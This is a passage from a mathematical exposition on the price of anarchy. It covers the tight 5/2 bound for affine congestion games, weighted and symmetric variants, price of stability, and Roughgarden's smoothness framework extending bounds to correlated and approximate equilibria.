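**One more user.** Fix an outcome $s$ and let player $i$ switch to $s^*_i$. On each resource of $s^*_i$ it meets at most $x_e$ other players, so the number of users there is at most $x_e + 1$. (If player $i$ was using the resource already, the number stays at $x_e$.) Hence

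$$C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \sum_{e \in s^*_i} \big(a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e\big).$$

**Regrouping by resource.** Now add these inequalities over all players. Resource $e$ appears once for every player whose optimal strategy contains it, which is $x^*_e$ times:

$$\sum_{i} C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \sum_{e} \big(a_e x^*_e(x_e + 1) + b_e x^*_e\big).$$

**The integer inequality.** The right-hand side mixes $x_e$ with $x^*_e$, whereas the two social costs keep them apart. For all nonnegative integers $y$ and $z$,

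$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2.$$

Take $y = x^*_e$ and $z = x_e$ for the terms with $a_e$. For the terms with $b_e$ it is enough that $x^*_e \le \tfrac53 x^*_e + \tfrac13 x_e$. Together these give

$$\sum_{i} C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \tfrac53\, C(s^*) + \tfrac13\, C(s).$$

**Averaging.** This last inequality holds for every outcome $s$, so it also holds on average when $s$ is drawn from $\sigma$. Combined with the deviation step, it gives

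$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \tfrac53\, C(s^*) + \tfrac13\, \mathbb{E}[C(s)],$$

and subtracting $\tfrac13\mathbb{E}[C(s)]$ from both sides leaves $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \tfrac52\, C(s^*)$.

The proof uses the distribution $\sigma$ only at the start, to apply the equilibrium condition, and at the end, to take the average. The steps in between concern a single outcome and would be the same for a pure equilibrium. The proof does not assume that the players choose independently, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. The deviation $s^*_i$ does not depend on the mediator's recommendation, so the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium would also suffice. Roughgarden later turned this pattern of proof into a general condition called smoothness.

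### Why whole numbers matter

To prove the integer inequality, we multiply it by 3 and move everything to one side, so the claim becomes $5y^2 + z^2 - 3y(z+1) \ge 0$.

- If $y = 0$, the left-hand side is $z^2$.
- If $y = 1$, it is $z^2 - 3z + 2 = (z-1)(z-2)$. This is negative only for $z$ strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers.
- If $y \ge 2$, it equals $\big(z - \tfrac32 y\big)^2 + y\big(\tfrac{11}{4}y - 3\big)$, and both terms are nonnegative.

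Apart from the trivial case $y = z = 0$, equality holds at exactly two points. At $(y,z) = (1,1)$ both sides are 2, and at $(1,2)$ both sides are 3. (In the paper on correlated equilibria, the printed lemma has the coefficients the wrong way round. Roughgarden notes the misprint and confirms that the proof uses the correct version.)

The inequality fails for fractions. At $y = 1$ and $z = \tfrac32$, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the right-hand side is about 2.42. This matters for mixed equilibria, because the expected number of users of a resource need not be whole. In their conference paper, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias therefore relaxed the inequality to

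$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{\sqrt5+5}{4}\, y^2 + \tfrac{\sqrt5-1}{4}\, z^2,$$

and the same steps then lead to 2.618. They state it for all nonnegative reals, which is too generous, since it fails at $y = \tfrac1{10}$, $z = 0$. The slip is harmless because $y$ counts the users in a fixed optimum and is always whole.

The later proof gets 5/2 by applying the inequality before averaging instead of after. Suppose that a resource has one user in the optimum, and one or two users in equilibrium with probability 1/2 each. The integer inequality holds with equality in both cases, so both sides average 2.5. If we instead put the average equilibrium load of $\tfrac32$ into the inequality, the $z^2$ term uses the square of the average load, 2.25, rather than the average of $z^2$, 2.5, and the right-hand side is too small.

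The mixed-strategy proof by Awerbuch and colleagues does not apply directly to correlated equilibria. It uses a formula for the variance of the load on a road as a sum of one term per player, and this formula can fail if the players' choices are correlated.

### A game that reaches 5/2

The bound 5/2 is tight because a small game attains it with a pure equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found a family of such games, and Roughgarden gives the three-player version with costs halved. This version has six resources, $u_0, u_1, u_2, v_0, v_1, v_2$, each with cost $x/2$, and every player has a short strategy and a long one.

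| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $u_0, v_0$ | $u_1, v_1, v_2$ |
| 1 | $u_1, v_1$ | $u_2, v_2, v_0$ |
| 2 | $u_2, v_2$ | $u_0, v_0, v_1$ |

If all three play their short strategies, nobody shares a resource and each player's cost is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If all three play their long strategies, each $u$ has one user and each $v$ has two, so each player's cost is $\tfrac12 + 1 + 1 = \tfrac52$. If one player then switches to its short strategy, it becomes the second user of a $u$ and the third user of a $v$, so its cost is still $1 + \tfrac32 = \tfrac52$. The long strategies therefore form a pure Nash equilibrium with a total cost of 7.5, while the optimum is 3.

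Every step of the proof holds with equality here. A player's two strategies have no resource in common, so a player who deviates adds one user to every resource in the new strategy. Each $u$ has one user in both outcomes, and each $v$ has one in the optimum and two in the equilibrium. The integer inequality holds with equality in both cases.

With only two players the bound falls to 2, and a shorter argument proves this for correlated equilibria as well. When a player deviates to its optimal strategy, it shares each resource with at most one other player, so its cost there is at most $2a_e + b_e$. If only one player uses the resource in the optimum, this is at most twice the optimal cost $a_e + b_e$. If both use it in the optimum, each incurs $2a_e + b_e$ there. The deviations therefore cost at most $2C(s^*)$ in total, and the equilibrium costs no more than the deviations.

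A ratio of 2 is attainable with two players who each have their own road with cost $x$ and can use the other's road for an extra fixed cost of 1. If both stay on their own roads, each has a cost of 1. If they swap, each has a cost of 2, and neither gains by going back alone, because sharing the road also gives a cost of 2.

The bound 5/2 cannot be lowered even if each player uses only one resource. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, constructed games where each player chooses one server from its own list of permitted servers and the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5/2. If the servers also have identical cost functions, they show that the ratio for pure equilibria drops to about 2.012. But their proof keeps only two strategies for each player, the one used in the optimum and the one used in the equilibrium. This works only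 when the equilibrium is a single outcome, so the proof does not directly cover correlated equilibria.

A bound on total cost also does little to limit any one player's cost. In an example from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, here with 91 players, player 1 has to use ten resources, each with cost $x$. Each of the other 90 players can use either ten private resources, at a total cost of 10, or one of player 1's. If they all use player 1's resources, nine to each, each of these resources has ten users and costs 10. This is an equilibrium because no player can lower their cost by switching. The total is 1,000, compared with 910 if the others all used their private resources, but player 1's cost rises from 10 to 100. For pure equilibria, the worst-case ratio of the highest individual cost in equilibrium to that in the best outcome grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

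### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, all players have the same set of strategies, as when everyone drives between the same two points. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that with $N$ players the correlated price of anarchy of symmetric affine games is

$$\frac{5N-2}{2N+1}.$$

This is 1.6 for two players, about 1.86 for three and about 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as $N$ grows.

The improvement comes from having more deviations to compare with. A player can now adopt any other player's optimal strategy, so its equilibrium cost is at most its average cost over the $N$ deviations $s^*_1, \dots, s^*_N$. Some of these strategies contain resources that the player is using already, and there the deviation adds no new user. Keeping track of this saving gives, for every outcome $s$, an upper bound on $N$ times the sum of the players' average deviation costs:

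$$\sum_{e} \Big(N x^*_e\big(a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\big) - a_e x^*_e x_e\Big).$$

The integer inequality bounds this sum by $\tfrac{N-1}{3}C(s) + \tfrac{5N-2}{3}C(s^*)$. Averaging over $\sigma$ and rearranging gives the result. The deviations are still fixed strategies, so correlation again does not affect the argument.

For two players, a game with ten resources of cost $x$ reaches a ratio of 1.6. The resources form two groups of five. In the optimum, each player takes one group, at a cost of 5. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses two resources alone in each group, and both use the fifth, so each has a cost of $2 \cdot (1 + 1 + 2) = 8$. A player who switches to a whole group has a cost of 2 for the two resources it was using alone, 4 for the two that only the other player was using, and 2 for the one that both were using. The total is again 8, so the player gains nothing by switching.

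The general version of this construction shows that the formula is exact for symmetric congestion games, but its strategies are not routes through a network. Whether games restricted to such routes could be as inefficient remained open for more than a decade, until Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* that they can be, for every number of players.

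### Players with different weights

In a weighted congestion game, where the cost of resource $e$ depends on the total weight $\theta_e$ of its users, the usual objective is the total latency $\sum_e \theta_e c_e(\theta_e)$. This is the sum of the players' costs, each multiplied by the player's weight $w_i$. When every weight is 1, it is the ordinary social cost.

Most of the proof survives. After multiplying player $i$'s inequality by $w_i$ and adding up, the terms with $a_e$ are at most $\theta_e\theta^*_e + (\theta^*_e)^2$, where $\theta^*_e$ is the weight on the resource in the optimum. But weights can be any positive numbers, so an inequality for integers no longer helps. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias looked for the best coefficients that work for all nonnegative reals and found

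$$yz + y^2 \le \tfrac{\sqrt5+5}{4}\, y^2 + \tfrac{\sqrt5-1}{4}\, z^2.$$

The correlated price of anarchy is therefore at most

$$\frac{(\sqrt5+5)/4}{1-(\sqrt5-1)/4} = \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 2.618.$$

The bound 2.618 was too high for mixed equilibria of players with equal weights, but it is the right value when weights can differ. Awerbuch and colleagues had shown that a pure equilibrium can reach it. Their example has four players and three towns, U, V and W. The roads from V and W back to U are free, and each of the other four roads has cost $x$ when the players using it have total weight $x$. Two of the players have weight $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$, the golden ratio.

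| Trip | Weight | Cost on the direct road | Detour | Cost on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ | through W | $2\varphi+1$ |
| U to W | $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ | through V | $2\varphi+1$ |
| V to W | 1 | 1 | through U | $\varphi+1$ |
| W to V | 1 | 1 | through U | $\varphi+1$ |

The third column gives the costs when everyone travels directly, and the last column gives them when everyone takes the detour. The detours are an equilibrium because a player who switches back to the direct road meets enough traffic there to keep the player's cost exactly the same. The total latency is about 18.94 for the detours and 7.24 for the direct roads, a ratio of $1 + \varphi \approx 2.618$. If all four weights are 1, the totals on the same network are 10 and 4, and the ratio is 5/2.

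With only two players, the price of anarchy is below 5/2, even if their weights differ. van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, found that the worst ratio of total latencies for pure equilibria is about 2.041, when one player is about 1.27 times as heavy as the other. If the social cost is instead the unweighted sum of the two players' travel times, the worst ratio is $1 + 2/\sqrt3 \approx 2.155$, when one player is about 2.73 times as heavy. For two players of equal weight, both measures give 2.

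### The best equilibrium

An upper bound on the price of stability, which concerns the best equilibrium, extends from pure to correlated equilibria because a mediator can always recommend a pure equilibrium.

The potential $\Phi$ provides a good candidate. With affine costs,

$$\Phi(s) = \tfrac12 \sum_{e}\big(a_e x_e^2 + a_e x_e + 2 b_e x_e\big),$$

which lies between $\tfrac12 C(s)$ and $C(s)$. If $s$ is the outcome with the lowest potential, it is a pure equilibrium, and $\tfrac12 C(s) \le \Phi(s) \le \Phi(s^*) \le C(s^*)$. Its cost is therefore at most twice the optimum, a bound that *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) extends to approximate equilibria.

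This argument uses only the potential. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also used the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium. They added twice the inequality $\Phi(s) \le \Phi(s^*)$ to the summed equilibrium inequality from the 5/2 proof and obtained a better upper bound of 1.6.

They also constructed games in which even the best correlated equilibrium costs almost $1 + \sqrt3/3 \approx 1.577$ times the optimum. The four-player case has four shared resources with cost $x$, numbered 1 to 4. Player $i$ can use either shared resource $i$ and a private resource that costs slightly more than 5, or the other three shared resources.

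Suppose that $m$ of the other three players choose three shared resources. Player $i$ then has a cost of $m + 6$ if it does the same, and slightly more if it uses its private resource. Choosing three shared resources therefore has the lower cost whatever the others do. No player would follow advice to do anything else, so the game has only one correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each shared resource has three users and each player has a cost of 9, whereas each would have a cost of only slightly more than 6 if all four used their private resources. The ratio is almost 1.5, and no mediator can improve on it. Versions with more players and more elaborate sharing raise the ratio towards 1.577.

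That left a gap between 1.577 and 1.6. Caragiannis and colleagues closed it by weighting the same two inequalities unequally, with $2\sqrt3 - 3 \approx 0.46$ on the one from the potential and about 0.54 on the one from the equilibrium condition. This lowers the upper bound to $1 + 1/\sqrt3 = 1 + \sqrt3/3$, which matches the lower bound. The price of stability of affine congestion games is therefore about 1.577 for pure, mixed and correlated equilibria.

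## What must a proof look like for its bound to carry over?

A bound for pure Nash equilibria carries over to mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria if its proof uses the equilibrium condition only once per player, against a deviation fixed in advance, and the rest of the argument holds at every outcome of the game, equilibrium or not. The proof of the 5/2 bound for affine congestion games has this form. Roughgarden described the form in general terms in 2009, called such proofs smoothness arguments, and showed how to rewrite many earlier proofs in this form.

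### Smooth games

A cost-minimisation game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, for numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$, if for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left-hand side is the sum of each player's cost when that player alone switches from its strategy in $s$ to its strategy in $s^*$. These $k$ costs come from $k$ different outcomes, so their sum is generally not the social cost of any single outcome. When $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small, a player who adopts its part of a good outcome does fairly well even if no one else adopts theirs. Roughgarden interprets this as a limit on how much the other players' choices can harm any one player.

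Suppose $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimum. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
C(s) &= \sum_i C_i(s) && \text{(definition of social cost)}\\
&\le \sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) && \text{(equilibrium, once per player)}\\
&\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s) && \text{(smoothness)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting $\mu C(s)$ and dividing by $1 - \mu$, which is positive, gives

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

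A game is usually smooth for many pairs $(\lambda, \mu)$, each of which gives a bound of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. The robust price of anarchy is the infimum of these bounds, so it is the best bound that a smoothness argument can prove. Every affine congestion game is smooth for the pair $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$, which gives a bound of $\tfrac52$.

We can find the best pair by hand for a small game. In the two-link game, let $s^*$ be the optimum in which player 1 uses link A and player 2 uses link B, with $C(s^*) = 2$.

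| Outcome $s$ | $C(s)$ | Player 1's cost if it chooses A | Player 2's cost if it chooses B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Smoothness requires the sum in each row to be at most $2\lambda + \mu C(s)$. The row for B, A therefore requires $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$, and the rows with collisions require $2\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$. Adding these inequalities and dividing by 3 gives $\lambda + \tfrac53\mu \ge \tfrac53$, so $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is at least $\tfrac53$. The pair $\lambda = \tfrac52$, $\mu = -\tfrac12$ achieves this value and satisfies the inequality when $s^*$ is any other outcome. The proof does not require $\mu$ to be positive. The robust price of anarchy of this game is therefore 5/3. This bound is correct but not exact, since the worst coarse correlated equilibrium has a ratio of only 3/2.

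Before 2009, several researchers had used special cases of the smoothness inequality, each for one kind of game. Roughgarden suggests that nobody arrived at the two-parameter version earlier because much of the early work concerned traffic made up of a continuum of negligibly small drivers, where, under a mild assumption, some best pair always has $\lambda = 1$. For example, if the cost of a road is $x$, the inequality to prove is $x x^* \le (x^*)^2 + \tfrac14 x^2$, which holds because the right side minus the left is $(x^* - \tfrac12 x)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = \tfrac14$, the bound is the well-known 4/3.

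### The extension theorem

Roughgarden's extension theorem states that the robust price of anarchy bounds the expected cost of every coarse correlated equilibrium. Let $\sigma$ be such an equilibrium and draw $s$ from it. The proof follows the one for pure equilibria:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[C(s)] &= \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(s)] && \text{(linearity of expectation)}\\
&\le \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})] && \text{(equilibrium, once per player)}\\
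&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})\Big] && \text{(linearity of expectation)}\\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)] && \text{(smoothness at every outcome)}\\
&= \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C(s)] && \text{(linearity of expectation)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}C(s^*)$, the same bound as for pure equilibria. Mixed and correlated equilibria are coarse correlated equilibria, so they need no separate proof.

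As in the affine proof, the second line uses only the fixed deviation $s^*_i$, so the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough. In the fourth line, the distribution may put weight on outcomes that are far from equilibrium, such as the collisions in the two-link game. The smoothness inequality holds for those outcomes too, so it also holds in expectation.

This also explains why bounds for weighted congestion games are meaningful even though some of these games have no pure equilibrium. Researchers stated the bounds for pure equilibria but proved them with smoothness arguments, so the bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, which every finite game has.

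### Where other proofs fail

The two-link game has a price of anarchy of 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for mixed ones, so no proof of the bound 1 can carry over to mixed equilibria. The bound has at least two natural proofs, which fail at different lines when applied to mixed equilibria.

One proof lets each player's deviation depend on what the other player does. In a pure equilibrium, either player could move to whichever link the other is not using, at a cost of 1. Each player's equilibrium cost is therefore at most 1, and the total is at most 2, which is the optimum. When the players choose links by tossing coins, this deviation is no longer a strategy, because a player would have to see the other's coin to follow it. The equilibrium condition therefore does not cover it, and the bound of 1 fails because each player's expected cost is 3/2.

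The same difficulty arises in network formation games. Each player is a vertex that pays for links to other vertices and wants to be close to them, and in many versions everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to its links from an optimal network while the rest keep their equilibrium links, the network may become disconnected. The sum of deviation costs is then infinite, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can bound it. In the proofs of the known bounds for pure equilibria, each player's deviation instead depends on the others' equilibrium links. According to Roughgarden, the price of anarchy in most such models is strictly higher for coarse correlated equilibria than for pure ones.

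(A deviation that depends on the player's own recommended strategy is a different matter, since a player in a correlated equilibrium does see that.)

The other proof for the two links keeps the deviations fixed but checks the smoothness inequality only at equilibria. As Roughgarden pointed out in a 2016 lecture, the argument for pure equilibria needs nothing more. Take any $M > 0$ and set $\lambda = 2 + M$ and $\mu = -M$. At both pure equilibria $C(s) = 2$, so the right-hand side of the inequality is $2(2+M) - 2M = 4$, and the table shows that the left-hand side is 2 or 4. The inequality therefore holds, and it gives the bound

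$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} = \frac{2+M}{1+M},$$

which approaches 1 as $M$ grows. When both players choose A, however, the inequality becomes $3 \le 4 - 2M$, and this fails once $M > \tfrac12$. Players who toss coins collide half of the time. Averaged over their four equally likely outcomes, the inequality becomes $3 \le 4 - M$, which fails once $M > 1$, exactly when the bound falls below the true value of 3/2.

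A proof can also run into trouble because the objective is not a sum. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, study games in which players want high payoffs $\pi_i(s)$, and they measure welfare by a weighted product, $W(s) = \prod_i \pi_i(s)^{p_i}$, where the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. The reason for using a product is that multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change anyone's incentives, and it leaves the ratio of two such products unchanged, whereas it can change the ratio of two sums. Their version of smoothness is

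$$\prod_i \pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})^{p_i} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*)^{\lambda}\, W(s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

For pure equilibria, this yields $W(s^*)/W(s) \le \Lambda^{1/\lambda}$ by nearly the same three-line argument, with multiplication in place of addition. For coarse correlated equilibria, Shilov and colleagues prove a bound only when $\lambda = 1$, so that $W(s)$ disappears from the right-hand side. They evaluate a random outcome by the product of the players' expected payoffs. If $\lambda < 1$, averaging leaves the expected value of $W(s)^{1-\lambda}$ on the right. This can be smaller than the same power of the product of expected payoffs, so the two do not cancel in the last step, whereas the corresponding terms do when the objective is a sum.

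### What the definition can do without

The extension theorem holds under somewhat weaker assumptions. Its proof compares the equilibrium with a single optimal outcome $s^*$, so the smoothness inequality has to hold for that $s^*$ and every $s$, but not for every pair of outcomes.

The proof also works when the social cost is at most the sum of the players' costs, $C(s) \le \sum_i C_i(s)$. Its first line becomes an inequality in the right direction, and the other lines stay the same. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) calls such objectives "sum-bounded" and states the extension theorem for them.

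Neither change weakens the conclusion, but when the objective is smaller than the sum, the best smoothness bound may be poor. Suppose each user of the two links pays a flat fee of 10, which we leave out of the social cost because somebody else receives the money. The fee is the same on both links, so the equilibria and their social costs do not change. But each deviation sum in the table rises by 20, and the row for A, A now requires $2\lambda + 4\mu \ge 23$. So $\lambda \ge 2(1-\mu) + 9.5$, and every smoothness bound is above 2, even though 5/3 is still a valid bound.

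*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) removes this problem with a condition called generalized smoothness:

$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - \sum_i C_i(s) + C(s) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

At an equilibrium the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left-hand side is at least $C(s)$, and the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ follows as before. The argument uses only fixed deviations and sums, so it works for coarse correlated equilibria too. The flat fee appears in both sums and cancels, which restores the bound 5/3. The new condition does not require the objective to be at most the sum of the players' costs. When the objective does satisfy this, every pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ that meets the original definition also meets the new one, so, as *When Smoothness is Not Enough* notes, the generalized bound is never worse than the ordinary one.

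Constants also matter when we include them in the social cost. If we subtract 0.99 from the cost of using either link, a player's cost is 0.01 alone and 1.01 when sharing. The incentives are unchanged and every cost is still positive. But the optimum is now 0.02, while the coin-tossing equilibrium costs 1.02 on average, 51 times as much. The bound 5/2 does not apply because the new cost function, $x - 0.99$, has a negative constant term. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that affine congestion games have no finite price of anarchy once negative coefficients are allowed, even if all costs remain positive and increasing. Their examples need only two players with two strategies each. Anyone who fits an affine function to measured travel times therefore has to check the sign of the constant before relying on 5/2.

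The extension theorem requires the deviations to be fixed, but they don't have to come from an optimum, which is just the most convenient place to find them. In the crossing game, let the optimum be that car 1 goes and car 2 stops. If the current outcome is the reverse, car 1 has a cost of 6 when it deviates to Go, and car 2 has a cost of 1 when it deviates to Stop. The sum is 7, while both outcomes have a social cost of 1, so smoothness requires $\lambda + \mu \ge 7$. The outcome in which both cars go requires $\lambda + 12\mu \ge 7$. Together, these constraints make the robust price of anarchy 7, far above the true correlated value of 2. The earlier proof of the bound 2 had both drivers deviate to Stop instead. Their costs then always add up to $2C(s^*) + 0 \cdot C(s)$, so the same five-line proof works with $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 0$.

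### Games in which players maximise payoffs

In some games it is more natural to give each player a payoff $\Pi_i(s)$ that it wants to be high, and to compare outcomes by their welfare $W(s)$. Such a game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if

$$\sum_i \Pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s)$$

for all outcomes $s$ and $s^*$. If the payoffs add up to at most $W(s)$, every coarse correlated equilibrium has expected welfare of at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the maximum. The proof is the same with the inequalities reversed.

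Valid utility games, which Vetta introduced, are the standard example. Each player chooses a set of elements, such as places to open shops, and the welfare $W(s) = V(U(s))$ depends only on the set $U(s)$ of all chosen elements. The function $V$ is nonnegative and submodular, meaning that a new element adds no more value to a set than to any of its subsets. Each player's payoff must be at least the welfare its presence adds, and the payoffs must sum to at most $W(s)$.

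If adding elements never lowers $V$, these games are $(1,1)$-smooth. To prove it, let $Z_i$ contain every element chosen in $s$ together with those that players $1, \dots, i$ choose in $s^*$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \Pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) &\ge \sum_i \big[V(U(s^*_i, s_{-i})) - V(U(s_{-i}))\big]\\
&\ge \sum_i \big[V(Z_i) - V(Z_{i-1})\big]\\
&\ge W(s^*) - W(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is the condition on each player's payoff. The second follows from submodularity, since $Z_{i-1}$ contains $U(s_{-i})$ and so player $i$'s elements add no more value to $Z_{i-1}$ than to $U(s_{-i})$. The differences in the second line telescope to $V(Z_k) - V(Z_0)$, where $Z_0 = U(s)$ and $Z_k$ contains $U(s^*)$. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, every coarse correlated equilibrium has at least half of the maximum welfare.

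A pure equilibrium can be this bad. Suppose two towns are each worth 1 to whoever serves them. Firm 2 can serve only the first town. Firm 1 can serve either, and takes all the customers if both firms are in the same town. Firm 1 earns 1 in either town, so it gains nothing by leaving the first. Welfare is 1 if it stays, but would be 2 if it moved.

Auctions show why it helps that the smoothness inequality need hold for only one optimal outcome. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira studied simultaneous second-price auctions of several goods, in which the highest bidder for each good wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Welfare is the total value of the goods to their winners. It includes the seller's revenue, so it is at least the sum of the bidders' payoffs. In Roughgarden's example, one good is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 2 to bidder 2, and neither may bid above its value. Any bids that let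 bidder 2 win are optimal, including 0 from bidder 1 and 1/3 from bidder 2. If the current bids are 1 and 2/3, bidder 1 wins and welfare is 1. If either bidder alone then switches to its bid in that optimum, it loses and gets nothing. The two deviation payoffs therefore sum to 0, but $(1,1)$-smoothness requires them to sum to at least $2 - 1 = 1$.

A better choice of optimum has bidder 1 bid 0 and bidder 2 bid its full value of 2. Bidder 2's deviation then wins the good against any bid $b_1$ and earns $2 - b_1$. This is at least $2 - W(s)$ because current welfare is never below $b_1$, so the inequality holds at every outcome. A similar choice works with many goods, provided each bidder's valuation is submodular and its bids on any set of goods total no more than that set is worth to it. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of these auctions therefore has at least half the maximum welfare.

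Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, apply smoothness to hiring. Several firms hire from the same pool of candidates, whose true values are unknown but the same for every firm. Each firm picks a source to rank the candidates, which may be a private evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier shown that a more accurate shared algorithm can be every firm's best choice even though the firms would hire better people overall by using their own evaluators. The new paper shows that the total value of the hires in equilibrium is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve.

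To see why, compare the current choices $s$ with any other choices $t$, keeping the firms in the same order. Some candidates hired under $t$ are already gone under $s$ when their firm's turn comes. They are all hired under $s$, so their total value is at most $W(s)$. The other candidates hired under $t$ are still available and are worth at least $W(t) - W(s)$. If a firm's hire from $t$ is still available, deviating to its source in $t$ gets the firm that candidate or someone ranked higher. The deviations therefore earn at least $W(t) - W(s)$ in total, so the game is $(1,1)$-smooth.

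The last step assumes that a higher-ranked candidate is at least as good on average. This can fail for a poor source, so Kleinberg and colleagues require that, for any two candidates and any two positions, a source is at least as likely to put the candidates there in the right order as in the wrong one. The ratio of 2 then also holds for correlated equilibria, and examples with many firms come arbitrarily close to it. If the condition is dropped, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

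### Approximate equilibria

A smoothness argument also covers approximate equilibria, in which players may pass up small savings. A distribution $\sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if

$$\mathbb{E}[C_i(s)] \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s'_i \in S_i.$$

The extra factor enters the proof at the one line that uses the equilibrium condition, so

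$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le (1+\varepsilon)\big(\lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}[C(s)]\big).$$

If $\mu(1+\varepsilon) < 1$, we can rearrange this to get

$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1-\mu(1+\varepsilon)}\, C(s^*).$$

For affine congestion games, the pair $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$ gives a bound of $(5+5\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, meaning players ignore savings of up to about a tenth, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.89. Roughgarden's 2015 manuscript has $5-5\varepsilon$ in the numerator, but this must be an error because the bound would then fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, even though every exact equilibrium is also an approximate one.

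The pair that is best for exact equilibria becomes a poor choice as $\varepsilon$ grows, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ it gives no bound at all. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* provides a whole family of alternatives. For every whole number $z \ge 1$, affine congestion games are smooth with

$$\lambda = \frac{z^2+3z+1}{2z+1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{2z+1}.$$

The value $z = 1$ gives the usual pair. A larger $z$ increases $\lambda$ and decreases $\mu$, which gives a worse bound for exact equilibria but a better one when $\varepsilon$ is large, because the factor $1+\varepsilon$ then reduces the denominator less.

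| $\varepsilon$ | Bound from $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$ | Bound from $(\tfrac{11}5, \tfrac15)$ | Bound from $(\tfrac{19}7, \tfrac17)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 3.10 | 3.54 |
| 1/3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.33 | 7.60 |
| 2 | none | 16.50 | 14.25 |

The usual pair is best up to $\varepsilon = \tfrac13$, the next pair from there to $\varepsilon = \tfrac54$, and so on. With the right $z$ for each $\varepsilon$, the bound is exact, and even pure approximate equilibria reach it. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a small change to the three-player game that attained 5/2 shows this. Give each resource $v$ the cost $x$ and each resource $u$ the cost $\tfrac7{12}x$. If all three players use their long strategies, each player's cost is $\tfrac{55}{12}$. A player who switches alone to its short strategy has a cost of $\tfrac{50}{12}$, so its old cost was exactly 1.1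 times its new one. If all three switch, each player's cost is $\tfrac{19}{12}$, and the ratio $\tfrac{55}{19}$ is the 2.89 in the table.

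## In which games does the carried-over bound cost nothing?

In congestion games, a smoothness proof can give as good a bound for pure equilibria as a proof designed for them alone, even though it has to work at every outcome of a game. For any set of allowed cost functions, the best smoothness bound for the whole class of games equals the worst case for pure equilibria. The same bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

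### Tight classes

To bound a whole class of games with one smoothness argument, we need a pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ for which every game in the class is smooth. Roughgarden calls the class tight if

$$\sup_{G}\ \text{PoA}_{\text{pure}}(G) = \inf_{(\lambda,\mu)}\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu},$$

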